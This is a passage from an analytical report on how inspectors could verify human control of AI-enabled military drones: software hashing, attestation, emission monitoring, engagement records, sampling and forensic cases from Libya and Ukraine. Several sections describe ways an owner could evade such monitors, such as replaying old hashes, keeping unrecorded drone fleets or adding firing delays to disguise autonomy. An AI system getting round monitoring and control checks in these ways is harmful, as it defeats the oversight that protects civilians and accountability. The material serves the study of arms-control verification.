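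Ordinary processors can also run models, only more slowly. Mittelsteadt accepted that small drones might use them but expected large, fast weapons to need specialised chips. Recent experiments show how little hardware a small model needs. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) ran a 76-kilobyte image classifier on an ordinary microcontroller, the kind of cheap processor found in sensors and appliances. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) ran four small models on a similar chip, for tasks such as sorting images and recognising spoken words.

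The limits of such hardware can help an inspector judge what a drone could do. The classifier in *VECODI* took 1.16 seconds per picture, during which a vehicle moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 19 metres. A drone with nothing better would struggle to follow a moving target, though it might manage a parked one. A larger conventional processor would be much faster. The absence of an AI chip is therefore only weak evidence that a human controlled a small drone. The same caution applies to Kallenborn's suggestion that wreckage without an AI chip very probably came from a drone that could not act alone.

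### Hashing the software

To detect software changes after an inspection, Mittelsteadt would have the inspector keep a hash of the software. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, so the inspector can keep the hash without holding the owner's secrets. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, either. On the next visit, the inspector hashes the software again and compares the two hashes.

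Hashing suits learned systems well because an inspector can hash a billion weights as easily as a page of code, and detect a change to even one of them, without understanding what they do. But a hash does not show how much has changed. A corrected spelling on the operator's screen and a new firing rule both produce a completely different string. A hash also covers only the files the inspector includes. If the setting that determines whether a drone waits for consent is stored in a file the inspector did not hash, an autonomous drone and a supervised one will produce the same result.

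Mittelsteadt imagined a device on board that would hash the software from time to time and broadcast the result, so that inspectors need not return. The obvious trick is for altered software to transmit the old hash. Attestation, a signed statement by a device of which software it is running, closes off that trick by giving the job to a protected part of the processor that the rest of the software cannot alter. The manufacturer gives this part a secret key, k. The inspector sends it a random number, r. The protected part computes the hash, h, of the software that the device has loaded and returns

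report = Sign_k(h, r)

The inspector checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that r is the number just sent, not one from an old recording, and that h matches the approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies the method to grant evaluation, the strength of the evidence depends on the design of the protected hardware, an up-to-date reference list and trust in the chip's manufacturer.

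Hashing the many gigabytes of a large model before every answer would be slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware hashes the frozen weights once, at start-up, and includes that hash in each later statement.

### From data centres to drones

Attestation is an established technique in phones and commercial data centres, but customers cannot always get it for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that Google and Amazon sell protected computing but do not extend it to the interfaces through which customers normally send requests to large models. An armed force that rented a targeting assistant through such an interface would get no signed proof of which model had answered.

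Researchers have more ambitious plans for data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between the chips, and sensors that measure their power use. Their plan is for installations that run thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that many of the parts do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested. Little of this would transfer to a drone, which carries a few chips and operates out of an inspector's reach.

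*VECODI* uses hardware closer to a drone's electronics and proves more than ordinary attestation, which shows what software a device holds but not what the device computed. Kiri and colleagues had the protected part of their microcontroller supervise each run of the classifier and sign a statement covering the program, the model and the result. Because the program itself reads the camera, the statement also shows that no other software tampered with the picture before it reached the model. A checker can confirm this without seeing the picture. Supervision added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 percent, to each run. Signing took another 230 milliseconds, which is tolerable for one statement per attack but would be a burden for every frame of a video. The protected code was 1,523 lines long, compared with 34,865 if it had included the whole classifier, so an inspector could realistically read it.

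This was a bench test on a development board. Kiri and colleagues designed its protections against malicious software. They assume that nobody physically modifies the chip or disturbs its operation, and that the model's supplier can be trusted. Those assumptions are sensible for a company worried about malware on a customer's sensor. But in arms control the suspect is the owner, who chose and installed the model and can keep the drone in a workshop for as long as it takes to defeat the chip.

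Rival states would find it just as hard to agree on a manufacturer they both trust. A state might order a domestic chip maker to certify a false key, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model, would remove the need to trust the manufacturer. But *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) treats them as requiring too much computation to be practical, and hardware proofs as the efficient alternative.

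Work on drones themselves is at an earlier stage. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a scheme for remotely attesting a whole swarm of devices. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists checking signed software at start-up as an available defence for small drones, but lightweight attestation across a fleet as a direction for research. Forces also have a tactical reason to avoid attestation in flight, since a drone that answers an inspector by radio gives away its position. Checks before take-off and after landing are more plausible, though a drone built to destroy itself on its target can only be checked before take-off.

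### Monitoring what the processor gives off

Mittelsteadt's last mechanism, monitoring the electromagnetic radiation from a working processor, does not require access to the software. With the owner's consent, an inspector would attach a sensor to the drone and build a dictionary of the patterns that the approved software produces. A pattern outside the dictionary would be a reason to inspect again. The sensor could not reveal what the new software did. Mittelsteadt counts this as an advantage, because an owner might accept a sensor that detects change but not one that reads code.

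He cites research in which this kind of monitoring detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019) tested the monitoring on an Arduino (a hobbyist's circuit board), a basic processor on a programmable chip and a small Linux computer, at distances of up to three metres. The Arduino ran the software of a syringe pump, a soldering iron and a robotic arm. In 25 clean and 25 infected runs of each, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every attack, even when the attack added only two lines of code. The Linux test was less realistic because the researchers spliced in signals from a different program instead of using real malware.

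Scaling this up to a drone's main computer would be difficult. The dictionary has to cover most of the paths a program can take, and Khan and colleagues point out that twenty nested yes-or-no choices already create 1,048,576 of them. They left processors with several cores to future work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped to fund the study, and its *LADS* page describes a programme focused on low-resource devices. Mittelsteadt adds that ageing circuits, power lines and jamming equipment could alter the readings.

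A monitor like the one in *IDEA* might miss a retrained model, because its signal depends mainly on the sequence of instructions the processor carries out, and a retrained model runs the same sequence with different numbers. Paul and Zuzak addressed this problem by measuring the power a chip drew, which also varies with the numbers. They altered their four models in three ways, the smallest of which changed four weights in the final layer. The altered and original models looked alike in the raw recordings. After filtering out the noise, and with 500 recordings of the original model for comparison, they needed only five runs on a fixed test input to detect every alteration, with no false alarms in 1,600 test cases.

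That is the best evidence that outside measurement can detect a changed model, although the conditions were favourable because the chip did nothing else and the researchers had wired a resistor into its power supply. The method also cannot distinguish tampering from a failing component.

Emission monitoring may expose more about a system than Mittelsteadt hoped. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues showed that the emissions of small Nvidia boards can reveal a model's weights. Engineers are responding with processors that hide such signals, like the one in *PermuteV* (2025). This kind of processor would keep a drone's weights secret, but it would presumably also leave an inspector's sensor very little to compare.

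### A matching hash is not a good model

Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) puts it. A model that confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles still has a valid hash, as does one with a hidden fault planted before the first inspection. A hash indicates trustworthy code only if someone has examined the source and can rebuild the identical program from it. Rebuilding matters because processors run a translated version of the source code, so an inspector who has read the source must also know that it produced the running program. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, arguing that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough.

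Advocates of zones can accept all of this, because a rule that reserves the fire command for a person holds however badly the recogniser performs, as long as the checkpoint stops the recogniser from firing the weapon. Rules about performance also need test results, and hardware can tie those results to a particular model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the owner sends an encrypted model into protected hardware, which runs an agreed set of tests and signs a statement linking the model's hash to the result. An inspector could later read the hash from a drone and look up that model's score without receiving the weights. The scheme tests a compressed copy of the model and treats the score as an approximation for the full version. A weapons inspector should insist on testing the file that the drone will carry, since compression can change how a model labels borderline pictures.

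The signed score is only as informative as the tests that produced it. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can find a planted fault by examining the model itself.

### When updates arrive faster than approvals

Suppose that a force updates its drones every two weeks and that an inspector needs 13 weeks to review a version. If the review of version 1 begins the day it enters service, the fleet will be running version 7 by the time the inspector approves version 1, and the approved hash won't match the software on any of the drones. If the inspector then reviews version 7, the fleet will have reached version 14 by the end of that review. The inspector could review four of the year's 26 versions, and each would have been replaced weeks before its review ended.

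Hiring more inspectors does not solve this. With six or seven reviews running in parallel, inspectors could review every version, but each approval would still come 11 weeks after the version was replaced. If forces install each update immediately, they run approved software for (T − R)/T of the time, where R is the review time and T is the interval between updates. This share is zero when R is longer than T.

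| Time needed for review | Updates every 2 weeks | Updates every 3 months | Updates once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 2 weeks | 0% | 85% | 96% |
| 3 days | 79% | 97% | 99% |

Emission monitoring is even harder to maintain, because Paul and Zuzak's method needs a new baseline for each device after every change to the model. A fleet of 500 drones with 26 updates a year would need 13,000 baselines a year. Learning in the field makes hashing harder still. If each drone adjusts its own weights as it flies, 500 drones will soon have 500 different hashes, none of which inspectors have seen before.

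Freezing the weights between releases prevents each drone's model from changing in the field. Drones may still collect data, but the developer retrains the model centrally and issues one new version to all of them. The force adapts somewhat more slowly, but its own engineers also know what each drone is running.

An approved-version list helps when a fleet's drones do not all update on the same day. The inspector keeps a list of acceptable hashes, and a drone passes if its hash is on the list. Removing a hash withdraws approval from a version that turns out to be faulty. The list does not speed up reviews, and it works best when the inspector hashes each zone separately, as Mittelsteadt's proposal allows. If only two of the 26 updates in a year changed the checkpoint or the release controller, the force could hold those two back for a full review and install the other 24 at once. The inspector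 would know throughout that the mission computer could not fire the weapon. The recogniser would still change every fortnight. A signed automatic test that took three days would cover it most of the time, but it would be much shallower than a three-month review.

Requiring signed updates would go further by preventing unapproved software from running. Many devices already start only software signed by the manufacturer. A weapon could require signatures from both its owner and the inspector. However, no state is likely to let a rival veto its software in wartime, and even a domestic veto could leave a dangerous fault in service while the fix awaited approval. A milder design would let the owner install an urgent update with one signature, while the protected hardware added the update's hash to a permanent list. The inspector could not stop the update but would know about it and could demand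 to review that version afterwards.

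## The case for proving human control after each attack

An approved hash establishes which software a drone was running when someone checked it, but not who ordered the attack on a particular truck three weeks later. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking the attack instead of the drone. They thought it virtually impossible to show that a weapon has no autonomous mode, because adding one might take only a software switch, and armed forces would find a search of their code far too intrusive. But a state could show after an attack that a person had ordered it.

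Gubrud, then at Princeton, and Altmann, a German physicist, wrote the proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that opposes autonomous weapons. Altmann restated it with some changes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). The proposal assumes a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and permits remotely controlled ones if a responsible person selects each target and decides on each attack. Altmann concedes that a ban on all armed drones would be easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and he does not expect them to give them up soon.

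### What the control station and the weapon record

For every attack, the state keeps an engagement record in a private "black box" at the control station. The record contains the video and other data on the operator's screen, a second video of the operator's hands and console, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander responsible. Gubrud and Altmann suggest storing the identity codes in physical keys needed to operate the weapon. The record begins just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to attack. A second black box on the weapon stores its own data about the launch or shot.

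Each end also has a "glass box", so called because anyone can check its public hardware and software. The control station's glass box stores the time of the command and a hash of the engagement record, but not the video. The weapon's glass box detects the firing and stores its time and a hash of the weapon's data. Right after the attack, the station sends its hash and time stamp to the weapon over the radio link, and the weapon's glass box stores a copy.

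A treaty body collects the hashes and times during inspections, when it also checks that the boxes work and are properly installed. Altmann would also let it download this data more often from a national server. Anyone who stole the whole collection would learn nothing useful about the attacks. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the treaty body asks the state for certain records, hashes them and compares the results with the hashes it holds. By then the state cannot edit a record without being caught, and it could not have known which records the treaty body would request.

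Altmann rejects live monitoring because it could interfere with operations and let an enemy obtain information. But checking records afterward might detect violations too late to meet Nitze's standard, because a war could be over before anyone opened the first record. The scheme would therefore have to work mainly by deterrence, since commanders would know that someone might later examine any of their attacks.

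### One attack, with times

Suppose a remotely controlled drone fires a missile at a vehicle on 3 March. The times here are invented.

| Time | Event | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11.0 | The drone's picture of the vehicle appears on the operator's screen | Nothing yet |
| 14:02:29.0 | The operator selects the vehicle | Nothing yet |
| 14:02:38.2 | The operator presses the fire switch | Station: time of the command |
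| 14:02:38.9 | The missile leaves the drone | Weapon: time of the launch |
| 14:02:43.0 | Both records end | Each box: a hash of the record at its own end |
| 14:02:44.0 | The station contacts the drone | Weapon: a copy of the station's hash and time |

Inspectors download the contents of both boxes on 20 April. On 10 November the treaty body asks for the record, the state hands it over, and the hashes match. An examiner then watches the recording, which shows the operator selecting the vehicle and pressing the switch.

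The command must come before the launch to have caused it. If the drone had fired on its own at 14:02:36.5 and the operator had pressed the switch afterwards to cover this up, the command's time stamp would be later than the launch's. The clocks must also agree closely, because only 0.7 seconds separate the command from the launch. If the drone's clock were one second slow, a lawful attack would look like a violation. The copy of the station's hash on the drone is evidence that the drone and the station were in contact at about that time.

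Time stamps in the right order do not prove that the command caused the launch. A drone that was about to fire anyway would leave the same time stamps, and so would a station where a program issued the command. The examiner needs the videos to rule out these possibilities, and even the videos may not show whether the operator exercised real judgement.

Gubrud and Altmann want states to be able to reveal only selected details of an attack. A single hash for the whole record would prevent this, because blurring one frame would change the hash. The glass box could instead hash each second of each video separately, so the state could hand over the seconds around the command and withhold the rest.

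### Weapons that destroy themselves

The two drones from the same production line carry warheads and fly into their targets, so a glass box on either would be destroyed on impact. For such weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station beforehand. The station stores the drone's data and its own, and computes both hashes.

This loses much of the scheme's strength. A state cheating with a missile-carrying drone has to deceive two boxes in different places, one of which can detect a firing itself, whereas with a self-destructing drone it has to deceive only the one at the station. The evidence also depends on a radio link that the enemy may be jamming. Altmann acknowledges that states still need to devise rules for these weapons and researchers have yet to study cheating systematically. The gap matters because self-destructing drones are already in wide use, including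 all those in the Libyan and Ukrainian cases below.

### How many records to open

A computer can compare the time stamps for every attack, but people have to watch the videos, so the treaty body would open only some of the records. Suppose a state records 1,000 attacks in a year, and in 20 of them a program gave the command instead of a person. If the treaty body picks n records at random, the chance that it misses all 20 is

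P(miss) = 980/1000 × 979/999 × … × (981 − n)/(1001 − n)

Each fraction is the chance that the next record is proper, given that all the earlier ones were. With 138 records the product falls just below 5%, so the treaty body has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

| Attacks without a human command, out of 1,000 | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 20 | 138 |
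| 5 | 450 |
| 1 | 950 |

The sample size depends mainly on the share of attacks that break the rule. If the state made 10,000 attacks and 200 of them had no human command, 148 records would be enough, so a large war would not overwhelm the examiners. Random sampling is poor at finding rare violations, even serious ones. Altmann would therefore also let the treaty body challenge particular attacks, for example when a force seems to have reacted too fast for a person to have decided, or when a swarm splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control.

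The treaty must specify what happens when a state fails to produce a record, as states sometimes will. If it excused states from producing 5% of their records, a state with 1,000 attacks could declare 50 records lost, more than enough to hide all 20 violations. Missing records would have to count against the state unless it could show, for instance, that enemy fire had destroyed the station.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. That is plausible for large drones flown from permanent ground stations, but less so for cheap drones that soldiers steer through goggles from a trench. In 2024 the scheme was still a concept that Altmann wanted engineers to develop and test in simulations. States could try it before any treaty exists by depositing their hashes with a trusted intermediary. A legislature's auditors could also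 hold the hashes to check compliance with a national rule.

### Evidence that needs no cooperation

A rival state or a United Nations investigator may have no glass box to inspect. Kallenborn therefore relies on evidence that the weapon's owner cannot easily withhold. His essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, a paper he and Marcel Plichta published in the RUSI Journal. He argues that arms control has focused on the production and purchase of weapons because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons require special materials and skills. Simple autonomous weapons require neither, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home. He proposes that investigators study how a weapon behaves in battle and what remains of it afterwards.

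Reaction speed can sometimes reveal that a drone attacked without human control. If a drone attacks a vehicle a tenth of a second after the vehicle comes into view, no remote operator could have made the decision. But investigators would need sensors good enough to time both events. A slow attack also would not prove that a person was in control, because a programmer could disguise an autonomous drone by making it wait three seconds before firing.

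The size of a swarm is similar evidence. Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that individual operators could control hundreds of drones at once. He adds that drones following preset GPS routes could look much the same, and that few people object to that kind of autonomy. Drones that change course together when something unexpected happens are stronger evidence. Small groups are weak evidence because each drone could have its own operator.

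Armies lose huge numbers of drones, so investigators have plenty of wreckage to examine. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones. Any surviving flight logs and video could show what a drone did in its last minutes. Commercial drones are easier to examine than military ones because investigators already know their parts and software. Kallenborn would also use intercepted orders, training and military doctrine, though these mostly indicate how plausible an allegation is.

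### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The allegation that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down soldiers in Libya comes from one paragraph in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel was monitoring an arms embargo, so it mainly needed to establish who had supplied the drone. The report lists the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations of the embargo and gives 27 May 2020 as the date the drone was identified.

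The panel gives much less detail about the drone's use. It attributes the attacks on convoys and retreating troops to remotely piloted aircraft "or" to autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions. Loitering munitions are drones that circle until they find a target and then fly into it. The panel gives no date, place or casualty for any attack by a Kargu-2. It says the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", but they may still have been connected to an operator.

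Others noticed these gaps soon after publication. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a project at Utrecht University, said it was unclear whether a person had supervised the drone. STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

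The most damaging criticism concerns the measurements. Pandemic restrictions limited the panel's travel, and it visited Libya only in late November 2020, six months after it had identified the drone. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* questions how anyone could assert full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic. The panel had good grounds for finding that Turkey supplied the Kargu-2, but it published no evidence of who or what chose a target. Engagement records might have settled this question, and Turkey could have used them to support its denial.

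### Captured drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence intelligence agency publishes what it finds inside captured Russian weapons, and it has repeatedly found the Jetson, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition models. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports that a Jetson enables the Lancet-3 to seek and track objects by itself. Tracking is compatible with human control, because an operator can choose the object first.

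The agency went further in its June 2025 report on another drone, the V2U, describing the ability to search for and select targets autonomously as the drone's key feature (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Yet the agency's parts list includes a radio relay, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, so the hardware does not rule out an operator. The Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia flew the drones in groups of two to about six, too few to meet Kallenborn's test for a swarm.

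The agency found the same ambiguity in a new version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. The agency's catalogue entry, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), identifies the computer as a Jetson developer kit. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025) reports that the drone could compare camera images with stored models and pick a target automatically. But Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Upgraded Shahed-136 Drone With Thermal Guidance* reports that it also had a radio control system. Examiners established that either a person or the software could have chosen the target, but they could not tell from the parts which had done so on a particular flight.

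The agency was more cautious when it found a Jetson in the S-71 cruise missile. It said the component "may indicate" the use of AI, in a statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026). A chip alone can show little more than that, since Jetsons cost a few hundred dollars and many companies use them for ordinary robotics.

A case from July 2026 provides much stronger evidence. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times investigated, and two independent Russian outlets, Meduza (*NYT*, 2026) and The Insider, reported its findings. Ukrainian examiners found a Jetson computer and a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The computer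 was not encrypted, so the examiners could read its stored images of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was meant to pick out a propane tank by itself. It failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

The missing antenna is the strongest evidence, because a drone that cannot receive commands meets Kallenborn's test for autonomy. Radio silence alone would have been weaker evidence, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting, though it does show that no operator was receiving the drone's pictures by radio. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable, as many in this war are, would also be silent and might have no antenna, but examiners could look for the cable and its spool.

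Some uncertainty remains. Neither outlet reports a log of the drone's final decisions, and the examiners inferred its choice of target from the code and the flight path. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed their computers, which Nvidia identified as Jetsons, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of the code comes from officials of the country under attack. A neutral laboratory could reduce the need to trust them by copying the computer's memory and publishing a hash of the copy before either side examined it.

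The finding might not settle whether the attack complied, either. A person chose the petrol station, but software was to choose the object within it. This would break the treaty that Gubrud and Altmann want, under which a person must select every target. But under Directive 3000.09, a lawyer might argue that the station's tanks are a target group that the operator selected, which would make the drone only semi-autonomous. Whether it was lawful to attack a petrol station at all is a separate question.

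### Attacks without a record

Altmann's sampling works only for attacks on the list. A state could keep a second set of drones without glass boxes, and opening all 1,000 records would reveal nothing about those drones' attacks. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon. They also expected that states could not easily hide the development and large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons would need. That argument was reasonable in 2013, but it is much weaker now that a computer costing a few hundred dollars can guide a simple drone.

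The remedy is to start some checks from attacks that victims, journalists or other states have reported. The treaty body would ask the suspected attacker which entry on its list matched the strike. The state would then have to open that record, because a matching time alone would be unreliable evidence. If a force made 2,000 attacks a day, spread evenly around the clock, one would occur every 43 seconds on average, so an unrecorded strike would often coincide with an unrelated entry. The video in that entry would show a different target. The state could still deny that the drone was its own, and the treaty body would then need the wreckage, so checking records works best combined with examining wreckage.

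Jamming creates a different problem because it affects honest states too. If the link fails after the operator has given the command, the station's hash may never reach the weapon, leaving a lawful attack with an incomplete record. This will happen often, since armies already use machine vision on a large scale, according to Meduza, to guide drones through the last stage of an attack after an operator has chosen the target. The treaty could accept the operator's final choice of target as the command and require the station to record it before the drone loses contact. If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the weapon has to hold its fire. Many forces would find that hard to accept, since overcoming jamming is one of their main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons.

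Evidence can also disappear after the attack. An enemy shell may destroy the control station, or an officer may delete an embarrassing video. The treaty body cannot recover a lost record from its hash, so states could keep copies in several places and send the hashes to the treaty body within hours. Wreckage is harder to protect because whoever reaches it first controls it. A state that expects to lose drones over enemy territory can also encrypt the drones' computers or fit them with small explosive charges. The examiners in Zaporizhzhia were lucky to find a computer they could read.

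### Rules that allow the weapon to choose

Proof of a human command is the wrong test when the rule does not require a command. Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons to fire without an operator's command, so doing so is not in itself a breach. An inspector who demanded proof of a command for every shot would report violations that had not occurred and might miss real ones, such as an attack outside the area the commander intended.

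Gubrud and Altmann allow an exception for systems that defend people against incoming missiles and shells when there is no time for a human decision. These systems would still need glass boxes and an accountable supervisor. They would also have to delay firing for as long as safety allowed, so that a person could intervene, and could never attack people autonomously. An inspector could check part of this by comparing the recorded times at which the system detected a shell and fired.

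Inspectors could use the same boxes to check compliance with the American rules if the boxes recorded different things. For an approved autonomous weapon, the record would need to include the order that activated it, the area and time limits that the commander set, the kinds of target allowed, and what the weapon sensed before each attack. An inspector who opened the record months later could then check whether the weapon had stayed within its limits, but the record could not prevent a violation.

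## The case for monitoring systems while they are in use

Advocates of continuous oversight would measure compliance during operations and act on the results as they arrive. The accuracy of a vehicle recogniser, for example, can decline for weeks before a mistake kills anyone. It produces thousands of outputs for every attack, but an engagement record covers only the attack, and an examiner may not open it for months. Advocates accept that forces must test a weapon before fielding it, but the approval applies to particular software, users and surroundings, all of which change.

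Changes in season, terrain and enemy camouflage alter the images the model receives. Operators who check every suggestion at first may check less once they are used to a system that is usually right. Software can change even faster. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Northrop Grumman flew a test aircraft for three hours while control passed among three companies' autonomy software.

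The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), is an influential early version of the argument. According to the chapter, fielded models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. The study called for aircraft that record what a model sensed and did, methods for detecting unexpected behaviour, and a way to return the data for retraining. It found that the air force's process ended too early, with testers handing certified models to operational units that had no trained staff, equipment or formal duty to monitor them.

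Two years later, staff of the Pentagon's AI office proposed making approval conditional in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Under their scheme, a system stays approved only while it operates within its agreed scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks. Its owner must reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unforeseen risk appears. An inspector could then ask for recent evidence as well as the original test report.

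Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical AI programme through the Pentagon's process for buying software and found weak or missing instructions on when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, but a programme office has to find it and decide how to apply it.

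### Logging inputs, outputs and overrides

Every other monitoring method depends on a log of the system's outputs. For each output, the log should include the image, the software version, the model's label and score, the time, and whether the operator accepted or overrode the suggestion. The log also covers the many outputs that lead to no attack, which an engagement record leaves out.

Override rates are easy to collect and provide evidence about human control. If operators in one unit reject 4% of an image-recognition system's suggestions, while those in another unit with the same software and similar terrain reject 0.1%, the second unit may have had images that were easier to classify, or its operators may be approving suggestions without looking. An inspector could use this difference to decide which unit to visit, but would need the visit to find out the cause.

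Overrides can also reveal faults that simulation missed. The Pentagon's AI dogfighting program beat a human pilot in a simulator before it flew in a real aircraft. Test pilots switched it off in response to many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers, says Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

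Logs are bulky. If each picture takes five megabytes, 2,000 outputs a day come to 10 gigabytes from one drone, which few military radio links could carry. The National Academies report that some developers of self-driving cars selectively save data from moments when the software and the driver disagree. This is an efficient way to improve a model, but it can miss errors that matter for compliance. If the model labels a bus as an armoured vehicle and the operator agrees, this method would not save the picture. An inspector should also ask for a random sample. Keeping one in 50 of the day's 2,000 pictures would add only about 40.

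### Testing for distribution shift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) defines three forms of distribution shift for medical software. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when snow covers a desert. In label shift, the proportions of correct answers change. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the correct answer changes, as when an enemy starts moving troops in ordinary buses.

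Label shift can make an unchanged model much less reliable. The recogniser in the earlier testing example had a precision of 82% when one picture in ten showed an armoured vehicle. If the front moves away and only one picture in a hundred shows one, 1,000 pictures will contain 10 armoured vehicles. With the same error rates, the model will find nine of them and wrongly flag about 22 other pictures, so its precision will fall to 29% even though its file still matches the approved hash.

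To detect a change in the inputs, a program compares recent pictures with a reference set from the original tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common method. It takes one measurement, such as brightness, and works out the share F(x) of pictures that score x or less in each set. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

Suppose 80% of the reference pictures have a brightness of 0.7 or less, but snow has reduced that share to 35% in this week's pictures. The gap is at least 0.45. With a very large reference set and n new pictures, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.36/√n only 5% of the time. That threshold is 0.34 for 16 pictures and 0.17 for 64. The program would detect the snow with 16 pictures, but it would need more to detect haze that produced a gap of 0.25.

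In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) used aerial photographs to test methods of detecting distribution shift. They trained three classifiers on one collection of scenes and ran them on two others. On the harder of the two, the smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and the best one's from 98.8% to 91.5%. The detection methods, tested on batches of 16, 32 and 64 pictures, generally caught the change more often in larger batches, although one did well even with 16.

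Detectors that judged each picture separately took less than four milliseconds but were far less reliable. With the smallest classifier on the harder collection, detectors set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pictures also flagged 83% to 88% of familiar ones. The experiments used a server's graphics processor and ordinary scenes such as coastlines, so a drone's computer might do worse. Even so, the results suggest that a unit could learn within a few dozen pictures that its surroundings had changed, but could not rely on a detector to identify individual pictures that would fool the model.

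A shift may also be harmless. Snow, for example, might trigger the detector while the recogniser still works well. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out this weakness in existing detectors. Repeated testing adds more false alarms, since an hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate raises more than one a day on average. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses both problems by looking for signs of rising error instead of any change in the inputs, and by controlling the false alarm rate as observations accumulate. The method has to estimate errors without access to the right answers, so it is presumably least reliable in conditions unlike any in its past data.

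Retraining can also invalidate the comparison. Almansour and Tonguz's detectors worked on the classifier's internal numbers, which change when the developer retrains it. The developer would have to run the reference pictures through each new version. That takes far less work than re-measuring the emissions of 500 drones, but it could be forgotten.

### Scoring against what turns out to be true

Concept drift does not show up in a model's inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that monitors detect it from the model's errors, which requires knowing the right answers. Staff can draw a random sample of outputs each month, find out what the objects really were and calculate the same scores testers used before fielding.

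Suppose testers approved a recogniser with a 5% error rate, and staff later check whether 200 of its outputs were correct. They should expect about 10 errors. If they find 18, the model has probably got worse, because an unchanged model would make 18 or more errors only about 1% of the time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a continuous version of this check, which tracks the model's average error since deployment and raises an alarm when that average rises too far above its level under normal conditions.

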